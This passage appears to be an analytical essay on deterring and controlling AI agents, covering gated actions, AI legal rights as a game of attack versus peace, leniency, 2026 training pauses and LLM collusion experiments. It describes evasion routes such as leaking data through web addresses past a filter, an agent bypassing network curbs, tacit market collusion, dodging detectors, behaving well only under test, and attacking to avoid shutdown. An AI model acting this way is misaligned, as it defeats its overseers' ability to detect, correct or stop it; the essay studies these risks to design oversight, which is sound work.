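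*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version, a closed market for AI agents. To enter, every agent, including those created by other agents, needs an unforgeable cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The market records transactions and decisions in a log that accepts new entries but no changes. Each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry would make the later codes wrong. Before taking on high-risk work, an agent must deposit a stake, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that breaches trust can also lose its credentials immediately.

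These measures affect the agent and its owner differently. Revoking credentials incapacitates the agent. Taking the stake deters the owner, who has money to lose, but deters the agent only if it cares about the stake. Linking an agent to its owner helps most when agents can change identity, since a restarted agent can still be traced to the same owner.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should deal with AI systems directly. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI system's conduct to its developers, deployers or users without giving the system any legal status. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, instead ask how the law should tell one AI agent from another when assigning liability. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems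 run. The company would keep its name and assets even if the agents inside it copied themselves or disappeared, and a court could confiscate those assets. The proposal assumes that AI agents need resources, above all computing power, whatever their goals. If so, confiscation would deter and incapacitate them, except for any agent that had obtained its computing power elsewhere.

All the schemes based on identifiers have a similar gap, because an identifier restricts only an agent that needs to show it. A service that also deals with ordinary software would find it hard to demand one from every visitor. Chan and colleagues add that agents' identifiers can be stolen, and that tying them to people threatens privacy and could discourage whistleblowers. Certificates are unreliable if their issuers don't check what they certify. TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often did not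 check them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure.

### Acting before the harm is done

A penalty is useless if the system can cancel it, as an agent could if it controlled the computer that carries out its suspension. The suspension must also stop everything the agent has started. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every task an agent has passed to others, so that stopping the agent stops those tasks too. They also propose automatic circuit breakers, which start by slowing down particular agents and can go as far as halting all non-essential activity.

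Speed also matters. If an agent takes ten actions a second and a human supervisor needs one minute to respond to an alarm, the agent will take 600 more actions before the supervisor responds.

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, makes a general case for checking actions before they happen. One boundary encloses everything a system can do, and the other everything its rules and checks cover. Different teams usually set the two boundaries, so they rarely match. Abilities that no check covers are a risk, and McCann calls checks on abilities the system doesn't have "theatre". In his example, an agent can query a database, send emails and browse the web, and a filter checks its emails for sensitive information. The agent reads sensitive data from the database, writes it into a web address and opens that address in the browser, so the data leaves the company without passing through the filter.

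Adding filters narrows such gaps, but McCann argues that even a small gap matters a great deal when an agent takes many actions. If checks cover 99 per cent of the ways it can act, and each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of falling outside them, the chance that at least one of 100 actions goes unchecked is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. After 1,000 actions it is almost certain. An unchecked action need not be a violation, but a system looking for the gap would find it sooner than these figures suggest.

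His alternative is to take away the agent's direct access to the world. The agent can run any computation, but its program can only describe an action, such as "send this message to this address". A separate gate reads the description, checks whether the agent has the necessary permission, and either performs the action or refuses. The agent has no other way to act, so every action passes through the gate. In McCann's own test, a typical run took 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it, so the checks added no measurable delay.

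McCann also relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever break a given rule. He concludes that overseers should check requested actions and stop trying to predict behaviour. The theorem is a good reason not to depend on prediction, but it isn't an argument against a monitor that examines one proposed action at a time and can block it. McCann accepts that such a monitor would itself be a gate.

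In McCann's data-theft example, the gate would receive the request to open the web address, but a check on permissions alone would let it through because the agent is allowed to browse. To refuse it, the gate would need to recognise sensitive data inside the address, which is the kind of judgement about content that he wants to avoid. A cruder rule could forbid all browsing once the agent has read from the database. This would be easy to check but would also prevent much legitimate work.

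McCann, who works at a company called Mashin, acknowledges several other limits. A gate enforces whatever rule it is given, even a bad one. It does not cover what a model says or intends, or how a group of agents behaves. Most existing agent software mixes computing with acting, so developers would have to rebuild it. A companion paper contains machine-checked proofs of the design, but these do not stop a system from persuading an administrator to widen its permissions. Tomašev and colleagues similarly worry that a capable system could manipulate the people who approve important actions, or send them more requests than they can read.

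Even so, gating has a large advantage over the penalties in the table. It incapacitates the system before any violation, so it does not depend on the system's preferences or identity, or on the overseer surviving a first violation.

### Giving the system something to lose

Harsh penalties can make a system more dangerous if they give it a reason to hide or fight back. Salib and Goldstein argue that present law gives AI systems such a reason by default. An AI system is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from the owner's. A system that understands this already expects to be switched off or reprogrammed, so threatening to shut it down for bad behaviour adds no deterrent.

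They model the situation as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking an AI includes shutting it down, retraining it and controlling it completely, so several levers in the table count as attacks if they permanently stop the system from pursuing its goals. In each cell of the payoff matrix, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
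|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, both when the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) and when it doesn't (5,000 instead of 3,000). In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked.

One remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs that don't attack. The AIs then get 1,500 from obeying instead of 1,000 from attacking, while humans get 3,500 from exploiting them instead of 3,000 from leaving them alone. This makes peace stable, but only narrowly, because obedient AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, which requires more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack yields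 3,999 in the original game instead of 5,000, no transfer can satisfy both sides. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because no one would be left to enforce it after a breach. But ordinary trade could make peace worth more than conquest. Humans might supply computing power that an AI could use for its own goals, and the AI might supply a cure for a disease. Both would gain from each exchange, and whichever side attacked would lose all future exchanges.

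As a rough estimate, if trade adds w to each side's payoff from peace, w must be more than 2,000 before peace (3,000 + w) is worth more than attacking a peaceful partner (5,000). If each round of trade is worth 100, the parties must expect more than 20 rounds. A system that expects its developer to replace it after five rounds would still gain by attacking. Even with enough trade, each side must also believe that the other wants peace, because in this simple version a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, which gives it 1,000 instead of 0.

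Giving an AI system property rights would help with graduated sanctions, because an overseer could then impose small fines without threatening the system's existence. Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as a precondition for imposing enforceable legal duties on AI systems.

The argument has several weak points. It assumes particular payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation. It also assumes that the system expects to be shut down however it behaves. If an operator could credibly promise to keep a well-behaved system running, the system would have something to lose without owning anything. But developers routinely replace old models, so the promise would be hard to believe. Human promises to respect AIs' property are also hard to believe, because a legislature can repeal a right, and people who expect AIs to grow stronger may be tempted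 to attack while they still can.

Property conflicts more directly with incapacitation. Fines can deter a system only if it has something to lose, but the system can use whatever it owns, so an overseer that wants to incapacitate it must leave it with very little. Computing power valuable enough to make a good fine may also be enough to run copies of the system or search for flaws in the gate. The A-corp partly avoids this conflict by leaving ownership with people, but the AI systems running the company would still control how it used its assets.

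Salib and Goldstein defend rights for AIs as a way to protect humans, and say that the case for them depends only on how AIs behave. Sunstein argues in *Who Has Rights?* that an AI without emotions has no moral rights and shouldn't have legal ones, but this moral objection doesn't answer Salib and Goldstein's argument. A more serious limitation is that their theory covers only AIs strong enough to threaten humans but not to win without risk.

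### Leniency for those who report themselves

Overseers can discourage concealment with fewer resources by reducing the penalty for violators that confess. Competition authorities do this with cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN revealed a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members paid €2.93 billion.

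The reduced penalty has to fall within a certain range. Suppose a system earns 800 from a violation and 600 from complying, and faces a penalty of 800 with a 36 per cent chance of punishment. If it hides the violation, it expects to lose 288. A confession must therefore cost it less than 288, or it will keep quiet. But the cost must also be more than the gain of 200, or the system could profit by breaking the rule and then confessing. At a cost of 250, complying earns 600, violating and confessing earns 550, and violating and hiding earns 512 on average. With R as the penalty after a confession, the rule is:

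V − C ≤ R ≤ pS

Such an R exists only if pS is at least V − C, which is the deterrence condition. Leniency can reveal violations sooner, but it cannot make up for a penalty too weak to deter. The exception is when the overseer can undo the violation after a confession and take back the gain, which allows a lower R.

When several agents collude, the overseer can also set them against one another. Idowu and colleagues propose full immunity for the first agent to report and smaller penalty reductions for later ones. Banerjee proposes a rule for pricing programs that guarantees the income of the first program to undercut a cartel if the others then cut their prices to punish it. If the guarantee works, the programs return to competitive prices immediately and no payout is needed.

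Idowu and colleagues list serious difficulties with rewarding agents for reporting collusion. Agents may accuse rivals falsely, and an overseer may struggle to verify a report that is a model's summary of its own reasoning. Agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent may also have learned to collude without representing its conduct as collusion, and so have nothing to confess. Copies with a common aim have little reason to race one another for immunity.

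### The suspensions of 2026

In 2026, two developers suspended some of their own systems and training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

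OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

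The pauses clearly incapacitated the systems they covered, since a model that isn't running can't break into anything. There is little reason to think that they deterred any. When a training run is stopped, the model doesn't learn why, or even that it was stopped. A later model could learn about the pauses from news reports in its training data, but they would deter it only if it expected the same treatment and wanted to avoid it. The September incident, which came after the August pauses, is poor evidence that deterrence failed, because nobody has shown that the agent involved knew about the pauses.

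The September pause was also a poor deterrent because it covered OpenAI's most capable models as a group. A model that had followed every rule lost as much as one that had not, so the pause gave neither a reason to comply. The pause made sense as a precaution, since OpenAI could not be sure which models would misbehave next. But it protects only until the models run again, and after that protection depends on what OpenAI has changed. OpenAI has said it will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards.

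The shelved release was closer to a penalty, because it followed from one model's conduct. A future model that understood this and wanted to be released would have a reason to stay within its limits during testing. It could obey the rules all the time or only when it recognised a test, and OpenAI's testers would see the same good behaviour in both cases.

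## Experiments with sanctions among people and among AI agents

Researchers can test whether sanctions change behaviour in a laboratory by threatening one group with penalties, leaving another alone and comparing the two. They can't test the suspensions of summer 2026 this way, because nobody can rerun that summer without them to see whether any AI system would have behaved differently. Social scientists have run such experiments with people for decades, and researchers now run them with AI agents too.

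### People who can fine one another

Most of these experiments are games played for real money. In a common-pool game, each participant decides how much to take from a shared resource, and the more they all take, the less each unit is worth. In a public goods game, each decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits every member, including those who pay nothing. In both games, a selfish choice earns the individual the most but leaves the group worse off. The experimenter then lets people talk or penalise one another and records what happens.

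Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. *Covenants with and without a Sword: Self-Governance Is Possible* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this claim in experiments with a common-pool resource. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not penalise one another. Others could penalise one another repeatedly but could not talk. A third set talked once and could then penalise one another. The paper concludes that people can hold each other to a promise without an outside authority to enforce it.

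Communication seems to matter more than punishment. Ostrom later took part in experiments where participants moved figures around a computer screen to harvest a shared resource. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports on these experiments.

Sanctions can protect a shared resource and still leave its users poorer, because the punisher usually pays a fee and the target pays a larger fine. Suppose that a group could earn 100 from its resource, but overuse reduces this to 40. Penalties raise earnings to 60, but members spend 8 on fees and lose 16 in fines, so they keep only 36, less than they had without penalties. When penalties are very harsh, real groups can contribute nearly everything and still earn less than they would have without them. An operator that suspends a useful AI system similarly loses the benefit of using it.

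Punishment also works less well when its targets can retaliate, and earlier research often found that it then brought no gain in efficiency. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested whether deliberation would help by having some participants discuss each decision in teams of three. Sanctions had only modest effects whether individuals or teams decided. This problem would not arise with an AI system that could not retaliate, but a system much more capable than its overseers might find a way to do so.

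Penalties on whole groups worked better in one experiment than the pause at OpenAI might suggest. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, people played a public goods game in which they received unreliable signals about what each of the others had contributed. Cooperation was higher under a collective penalty than under individual penalties or none. A group penalty is useful when an overseer cannot tell who broke the rule, but it deters only members who believe that their own conduct affects whether the group is penalized. Members of a small group can reasonably believe this, but the models covered by OpenAI's pause had little reason to.

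*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) compares rising and fixed penalties in a common-pool game. Participants could sanction one another using either graduated sanctions, which grew more severe with the offender's record, or strict sanctions, which did not. Some groups chose their type of sanction and others had it imposed on them. Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. There was only partial evidence that letting groups choose helped.

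This result strengthens the field evidence on graduated sanctions, which was fairly weak. Well-run villages may be more likely to adopt a scale of penalties, in which case the scale would not explain their success. That explanation is ruled out when an experimenter imposes the type of penalty, but it still applies to groups that chose their own. The advantage appeared only over time. This makes sense because a scale based on past conduct can do little until participants have a record. The participants were people judging other people, and the experiment included no designed difference in ability between those who punished and those who were punished.

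### A market run by language models

The most direct test of enforced penalties on AI agents is the simulated two-firm market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose governance graph supplied the worked example of rising fines. The market follows the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total.

The design copies a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, and their figures show how strong the temptation to collude was. One firm makes product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and its rival's costs are the other way round. For each product:

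price = 100 − total output ÷ 2

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. The price is about 63 dollars, and each firm earns about 1,444 dollars a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at 70 dollars and earns 1,800 dollars, about 25 per cent more. Either firm could then earn another 200 dollars in a single round by entering its rival's market, but the rival could retaliate in the next. The prospect of retaliation can keep the market divided even if the firms never communicate.

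The models could not exchange messages in this experiment. Each model received up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes on its plans and what it had learned. Lin and colleagues had found that two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, came to divide the market under these conditions. In all ten runs they reported for these costs, each product ended up almost entirely with the firm that could make it more cheaply.

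Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, they prompted each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and gave it no rules about competition. In the second, they added a written ban on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, with a warning that someone might be monitoring the firms' decisions. In the third, the governance graph deducted penalties from firms' profits, and each firm received a notice every round with its own standing, its rival's standing and how to recover.

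The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which makes six configurations. Each configuration had 15 runs under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

The researchers scored each run by measuring how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised. For a firm with two products, specialisation is the difference between its two outputs divided by their sum. The researchers compared both measures with the values expected under competition and assigned the run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). With the costs above, a competing firm puts 64 per cent of its output into the product it makes more cheaply, and any higher share counts as at least mild collusion. On specialisation alone, the collusion is rated moderate above 67 per cent, strong above 74 and severe above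 84.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with mild collusion | 10 | 10 | 43 |
| Runs with moderate collusion | 16 | 18 | 25 |
| Runs with strong collusion | 19 | 22 | 17 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Mean total profit (dollars) | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforced penalties reduced severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent, while the written ban made little difference. Enforcement did not eliminate collusion. Almost a quarter of the runs with enforced penalties still ended in the top two tiers, and no run under any regime reached tier 0.

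The results for each configuration show how consistent the effect was.

| Models in the market | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
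| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforced penalties lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If penalties had no effect and each configuration were as likely to rise as to fall, all six would move in the same direction 2 times in 64, or about 3 per cent of the time, which is the smallest figure a test of this kind can give with six configurations. The paper also reports far smaller probabilities, some below one in a trillion, but they are calculated as if the 90 runs were independent, and many runs involve the same models. The six configurations are not independent either, since they are combinations of only three models. The effect is large enough that it probably isn't chance, but the experiment is much better evidence about these three models than about language models in general.

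The effect of the written ban is harder to judge. It seemed to help with Grok-4 Fast and to backfire with GPT-5 Mini. With 15 runs per condition and the spread the researchers found, a difference of about 0.7 between two averages could easily arise by chance in at least one of six comparisons. The ban may have worked on one model and not on another, or it may have had no effect.

Pairing models from different companies did not prevent collusion. Without rules, the mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the identical pairs 2.98. The models coordinated without exchanging any messages, which weakens the hope that AI systems from rival makers will be unable to coordinate.

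### What the penalties did

Over the 90 governed runs, the institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, an average of more than three warnings and nearly five fines per run. It also suspended firms 12 times, and it took some action in 81 of the runs. If the threat of penalties had been enough to deter firms, most runs would have passed without a fine. Firms often seem to have divided the market first and changed course after being penalised, if they changed at all.

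In theory, the fines should have been large enough to deter firms from dividing the market. Doing so in the market described above gained a firm about 356 a round, while the lowest fine, 35 per cent of 1,800, would have cost it 630. A firm that expected this fine at least 57 per cent of the time would have done better to compete. But the firms did not know the detector's thresholds, and the first offence brought only a warning, so they may have had to learn from experience how likely a fine was.

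Some firms kept breaking the rules after being fined. In one run, a round 25 notice to a GPT-5 Mini firm listed its penalty rate as 100 per cent of profits and showed no clean rounds. The firm had paid 3,028 dollars in fines, the last of them 1,442 dollars in round 11, fourteen rounds earlier. Even the highest fine had not brought it back into compliance. Its rival was in good standing at the time of the notice.

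The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Only firms under the governance graph received notices, which contained threats as well as advice, such as to diversify across products. A model might follow that advice because it is good at following instructions, regardless of the fine. Testing this would require sending the same notices without collecting any money. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied several parts of the institution while choosing its settings, including how prominent the fines were, but they don't report what each part contributed.

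They also did not compare rising penalties with a flat one. The results are evidence that enforcement works better than a written ban, but not that rising penalties work better than a single fine of 75 per cent would have. The experiment by van Klingeren and Buskens is better evidence on that question, although its participants were people.

The score has another weakness because the tiers measure the same two things that the detector looked for, concentrated markets and specialised firms. A firm that learned to avoid triggering the detector would also improve its score, whether or not it had stopped colluding. For example, suppose that both firms in the market above cut their output of both products by 23 per cent. Each still puts 64 per cent of its output into its cheaper product, so the run would count as tier 0. But each firm now earns about 1,588 a round instead of 1,444, and the price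 rises to almost 72 dollars, which is more than the 70 dollars that customers pay when the firms divide the market completely.

The detector's only signal that might have caught this was a sudden change by both firms in the same direction, which they could have avoided triggering by cutting output gradually. The written ban explicitly prohibited restricting output, but the notices to governed firms did not list it among the monitored conduct. The practice probably wasn't common, since total profits fell by 16 per cent under enforcement. But fines account for some of that fall, and the paper does not separate them from the effect of lower prices, so the evidence from profits is inconclusive.

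The tiers are also stricter than one of the institution's rules. The concentration limit for regaining good standing allows a split of 77 to 23, but if both firms divided their output that way, the run would count as strong collusion. Other conditions for recovery may have ruled out such a split in practice.

The researchers chose the penalties by testing a small set of institutions, discarding those that failed to reduce severe collusion and checking the best on a second family of models. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs for the published comparison. This was the right approach, because the winner might have done well in the earlier tests by luck. The new runs do not show how a set of penalties would perform in a market it had not been tuned for. The paper describes no similar search for the most effective wording of the ban, so the comparison probably favored the penalties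 slightly.

The experiment's greatest limitation for the present question is that it did not require a less capable mind to judge a more capable one. The overseer was a fixed program that read complete and accurate records of every firm's output. The firms could not hide a sale, persuade the program to overlook one or interfere with the fine, and the program could calculate a firm's market share without understanding the firm's strategy. The models were also small, fast versions from 2025, well behind today's leading systems.

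The researchers also supplied the motive by telling each model to maximise profit, which the fine then reduced. This shows that language models can respond to penalties on a goal they have been given, but not that a fine would influence a system with aims of its own, for which money might be unimportant. The researchers acknowledge that the market is a narrow setting, and propose tests with three or more firms and with firms that can talk to each other.

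### Warnings that nobody acts on

Few programs always carry out their penalties. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) studied agents whose software did not act on its own warnings. In these agents, a model writes a plan and reviews it, and a controlling program carries it out. Wang inserted a harmful step into the plan and compared two versions of the controlling program, one that recorded the reviewer's warning and went ahead, and one that stopped at any warning. The reviewer was the same in both, so the comparison separates the enforcement rate from the detection rate.

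Across 50 tasks, five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, carried out the harmful step in 26 to 58 per cent of runs when the controlling program ignored their warnings, and in 0 to 2 per cent when it obeyed them. At most 2 per cent of harmless tasks triggered a stop. In a larger set of 200 tasks, obeying warnings reduced the combined success rate of the attacks from 58.0 to 5.3 per cent. Most of the remaining successful attacks were on Grok-4.3, which had a 31.7 per cent attack success rate because the controlling program could not interpret its warnings.

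This very small change produces a striking improvement through incapacitation rather than deterrence. An operator whose program doesn't act on a decent reviewer's findings should fix the program before buying a better reviewer.

Wang overstates the theory, however. The paper's formula implies that almost every attack should succeed if nobody acts on warnings, but the paper wrongly treats a measured success rate of 48.3 per cent as a match. About half of the attacks failed for some other reason. The comparison between the two programs does not depend on the formula, so this mistake does not affect it.

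Enforcement also doesn't help when the reviewer misses the problem. Wang tested ten openly available models as reviewers and found that the strongest planner was the least reliable reviewer. An overseer's general ability may be a poor predictor of how well it oversees. Even with enforcement on, when an attacker could try eight versions of one kind of attack, at least one got past the defences 58.9 per cent of the time.

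According to its title, the paper also explains Emergence World, a simulation in which the company Emergence AI left advanced agents to run their own societies without supervision. Its records describe crime, starvation and enforced conformity, with no outside attacker. Wang uses these outcomes as a motivating analogy. The experiments on planted instructions do not show that missing enforcement caused any of them, and too much enforcement seems a likelier cause of the conformity than too little. Explaining the outcomes would require comparing two versions of the same society, one with penalties and one without.

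### The missing experiment

Existing experiments each contain part of a better test. The oversight games of Engels and colleagues put weaker players against stronger ones but had no graduated penalties. The Cournot market had graduated penalties but no weaker overseer. Van Klingeren and Buskens compared two kinds of penalty among people. None of these experiments varied both the capability gap and the schedule of penalties, so they don't show whether graduated sanctions that work among equals still work when the governed party is more capable.

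It is hard to predict how a wider capability gap would affect the advantage of graduated sanctions over a flat penalty. Suppose the severe penalty comes with the third recorded violation. An overseer that recognises 80 per cent of violations will reach that point after about four violations on average, while one that recognises only 20 per cent will reach it after 15. With the weaker overseer, a flat penalty imposed at the first recorded violation would arrive after an average of five. On this reasoning, graduated sanctions should lose their advantage as the gap grows. But a weaker overseer may also accuse innocent systems more often, and then a mild first penalty does less damage. Either effect could be larger.

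An experiment could test this by replacing the market's detector with a language model that reads incomplete records. The firms could be less capable than this overseer, about equal to it, or much more capable. Each condition would run with three schedules: notices that carry no penalty, a flat fine, and a rising fine. The flat fine should cost a typical violator about as much in total as the rising fines, or the experiment would compare harsh penalties with lenient ones. The researchers would also need a complete record that the overseer never receives, to tell obedience from successful concealment. They should measure total output and prices as well as market shares.

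Such an experiment would be manageable, since 90 runs for each of the nine combinations make 810 runs, three times as many as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reported. If the results varied about as much as theirs did, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 of a tier between two schedules. The most important question is whether this difference changes as the gap widens, and the experiment would have the same chance of detecting a change of about 0.6 of a tier. These estimates treat the runs as independent, so the experiment would need several families of models to give a general answer.

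*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a research programme that could include a test like this. Human communities with different rules also differ in their members, resources and history, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the rules. Researchers can give populations of AI agents the same models, tasks and resources, change only the rules, and repeat the trial many times. They can also test several rules in every combination to find out whether one rule strengthens or undermines another.

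Törnberg's examples come from science, where AI agents already write and review papers. In one, an agent's operator earns credits by providing adequate reviews and must spend them to submit papers, so anyone who won't review eventually can't publish. Researchers could compare this with voluntary reviewing. Törnberg thinks credits might encourage superficial reviews or collusion, and suggests reviewing the reviews. Other trials could compare reviewers who judge papers separately with reviewers who discuss them first.

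Törnberg wants researchers to measure what a population of agents can achieve separately from whether the agents keep to the aims people have set and resist unauthorised coordination. A set of rules might improve the first and damage the second. In the Hugging Face incident, with which he begins, coordination made agents more effective at something nobody had asked them to do. Researchers could test what a population can achieve with problems that have known answers or papers that contain planted errors. He also wants the trials to look for habits and hierarchies that no written rule created, and to include deliberate attempts to exploit the rules.

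The programme has no results yet. Törnberg has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, which puts several of his principles into practice and records its activity in a public log. He designed and runs it himself, so an independent evaluation would be valuable. His proposed trials don't include rising penalties or overseers weaker than the agents they oversee, though the method would suit both.

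Matching removes differences between the two populations but not between the experiment and ordinary work, a limit that matters more as agents become more capable. If the agents recognise that they are in a trial and behave well for that reason, both populations will do so, and comparing them will not reveal it.

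## What several independent authorities add and what they cost

A second authority helps when the first one knows about a violation and does nothing, applies a bad rule, or has come to side with the party it should control. Extra authorities therefore mainly raise the enforcement rate in the formula for the chance of punishment, whereas extra monitors mainly raise the detection rate by catching violations the first monitor misses. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff advised that there was no need to stop the test in which agents had improvised a message board, and nobody outside the company knew enough to overrule them.

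### What a second authority can do

Scholars of fisheries, forests and rivers often favour systems with many authorities. *Polycentric Systems of Governance* (Carlisle and Gruby, 2019) identifies three common claims about these systems: they adapt better to change, their rules suit local conditions better, and the failure of one authority does less damage.

They illustrate the last claim with an example from Elinor Ostrom. Suppose every new fishing rule has a one in ten chance of failing. If one agency regulates a whole coast, its rule fails along the whole coast 10 per cent of the time. If three independent authorities each regulate their own stretch, rules fail along the whole coast only 0.1 per cent of the time.

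However, the chance that at least one authority fails rises from 10 to 27 per cent. That is tolerable on a coast, because the fish in the other two stretches survive and the authority that failed can copy its neighbours. Dividing control this way is a bad idea if one failure harms everyone, as it might if a lax authority let a dangerous AI system onto the internet. To guard against that, the authorities need to overlap, so that each can stop the same system. Harm then occurs only if all three fail, and the chance of that is again 0.1 per cent if they fail independently. A common cause of failure, such as reliance on the same faulty test, would raise it.

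Overlap also makes the authorities harder to capture. If a company had a 20 per cent chance of winning over each regulator, it would have a 4 per cent chance of winning over two, provided the attempts were independent. Carlisle and Gruby cite Sovacool, who expects many levels of government to resist capture for this reason. But they also cite Adger and colleagues, who found that powerful groups can dominate meetings between different levels of government. A company that wanted to influence five regulators might therefore concentrate on the committee where all five agree on a position.

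Local knowledge could be especially useful to overseers less capable than the system they oversee. A medicines regulator doesn't need to understand how a language model works to see that a prescription would kill the patient, and a financial supervisor can recognise a manipulated price. Each may be far less capable than the system overall but still know its field well enough to catch some violations. Local knowledge helps only with harms that fall within some authority's field.

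Several authorities can also try different rules at the same time. For example, one could require developers to report incidents within a day and another within a week, and they could compare how many reports they received and how useful these were. But Carlisle and Gruby point out that independent authorities may all settle on the same policy. The method also requires that a failed trial does only tolerable harm and that the authorities share their results.

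Some good evidence supports having many authorities. In studies of American police in the 1970s, metropolitan areas with many separate forces regularly did better than more centralised ones on efficiency and on some measures of effectiveness, such as responsiveness. But these studies measured how well the forces served residents and did not test whether several authorities can control a party that is trying to evade them all.

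### Nobody's job

When several authorities have the same duty, each may leave it to the others. Carlisle and Gruby describe research by Lieberman on the control of infectious disease in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several public bodies had the same or similar tasks. Citizens could not tell which body to blame. Each had good reason to shirk, because it could rely on the others and would probably escape blame for doing nothing.

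A standard model in game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, shows that this can happen without any laziness or corruption. Suppose that each authority values having a violation dealt with at 10, and that acting costs it 2. An authority on its own will always act. If there are several, and action by any one is enough, each would prefer that another paid the cost. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, with n authorities:

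chance that nobody acts = (cost ÷ benefit)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

The chance that no authority acts is 4 per cent with two authorities, 9 per cent with three and 13 per cent with five. It would fall as authorities were added if each one acted independently. An obvious remedy is to give one named authority a deadline and let a second take over if the first misses it.

The formal structure of authority determines little about how well a system performs. New York City and Flint, Michigan, both supply water under local, state and federal authority. New York's system has been an international model for decades, while Flint's became notorious in the 2010s for a series of errors and neglect.

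Having several authorities can also encourage forum shopping, in which a developer seeks approval from the most lenient one. Suppose that each of three authorities would independently approve a dangerous system by mistake 20 per cent of the time. If approval by any one of them lets the developer operate everywhere, the dangerous system gets through 49 per cent of the time. If the developer needs all three approvals, it gets through only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if each authority also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe systems, requiring all three approvals blocks 14 per cent of them. So several authorities can be stricter or laxer than one, depending on how many approvals a developer needs.

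Authorities can also give conflicting orders. A safety regulator might tell a company to keep every record of what its agents did, while a data protection regulator tells it to delete the records that contain personal details. The company cannot obey both, so it may follow whichever order suits it and use that order as an excuse for disobeying the other. Polycentric systems therefore need ways to settle disputes. Carlisle and Gruby recommend having several, including informal ones, because going to court is slow and expensive, and appealing to a higher level of government tends to shift power upwards.

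Joint action is also slow, because it has to wait for the slowest member. The agents that attacked Hugging Face compromised its systems within three days, and few committees of regulators could meet and agree in that time. One solution is to let any authority suspend a system for a few days on its own and require wider agreement only for a longer suspension. But the operator would then face false alarms from every authority instead of just one.

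### Conditions and decay

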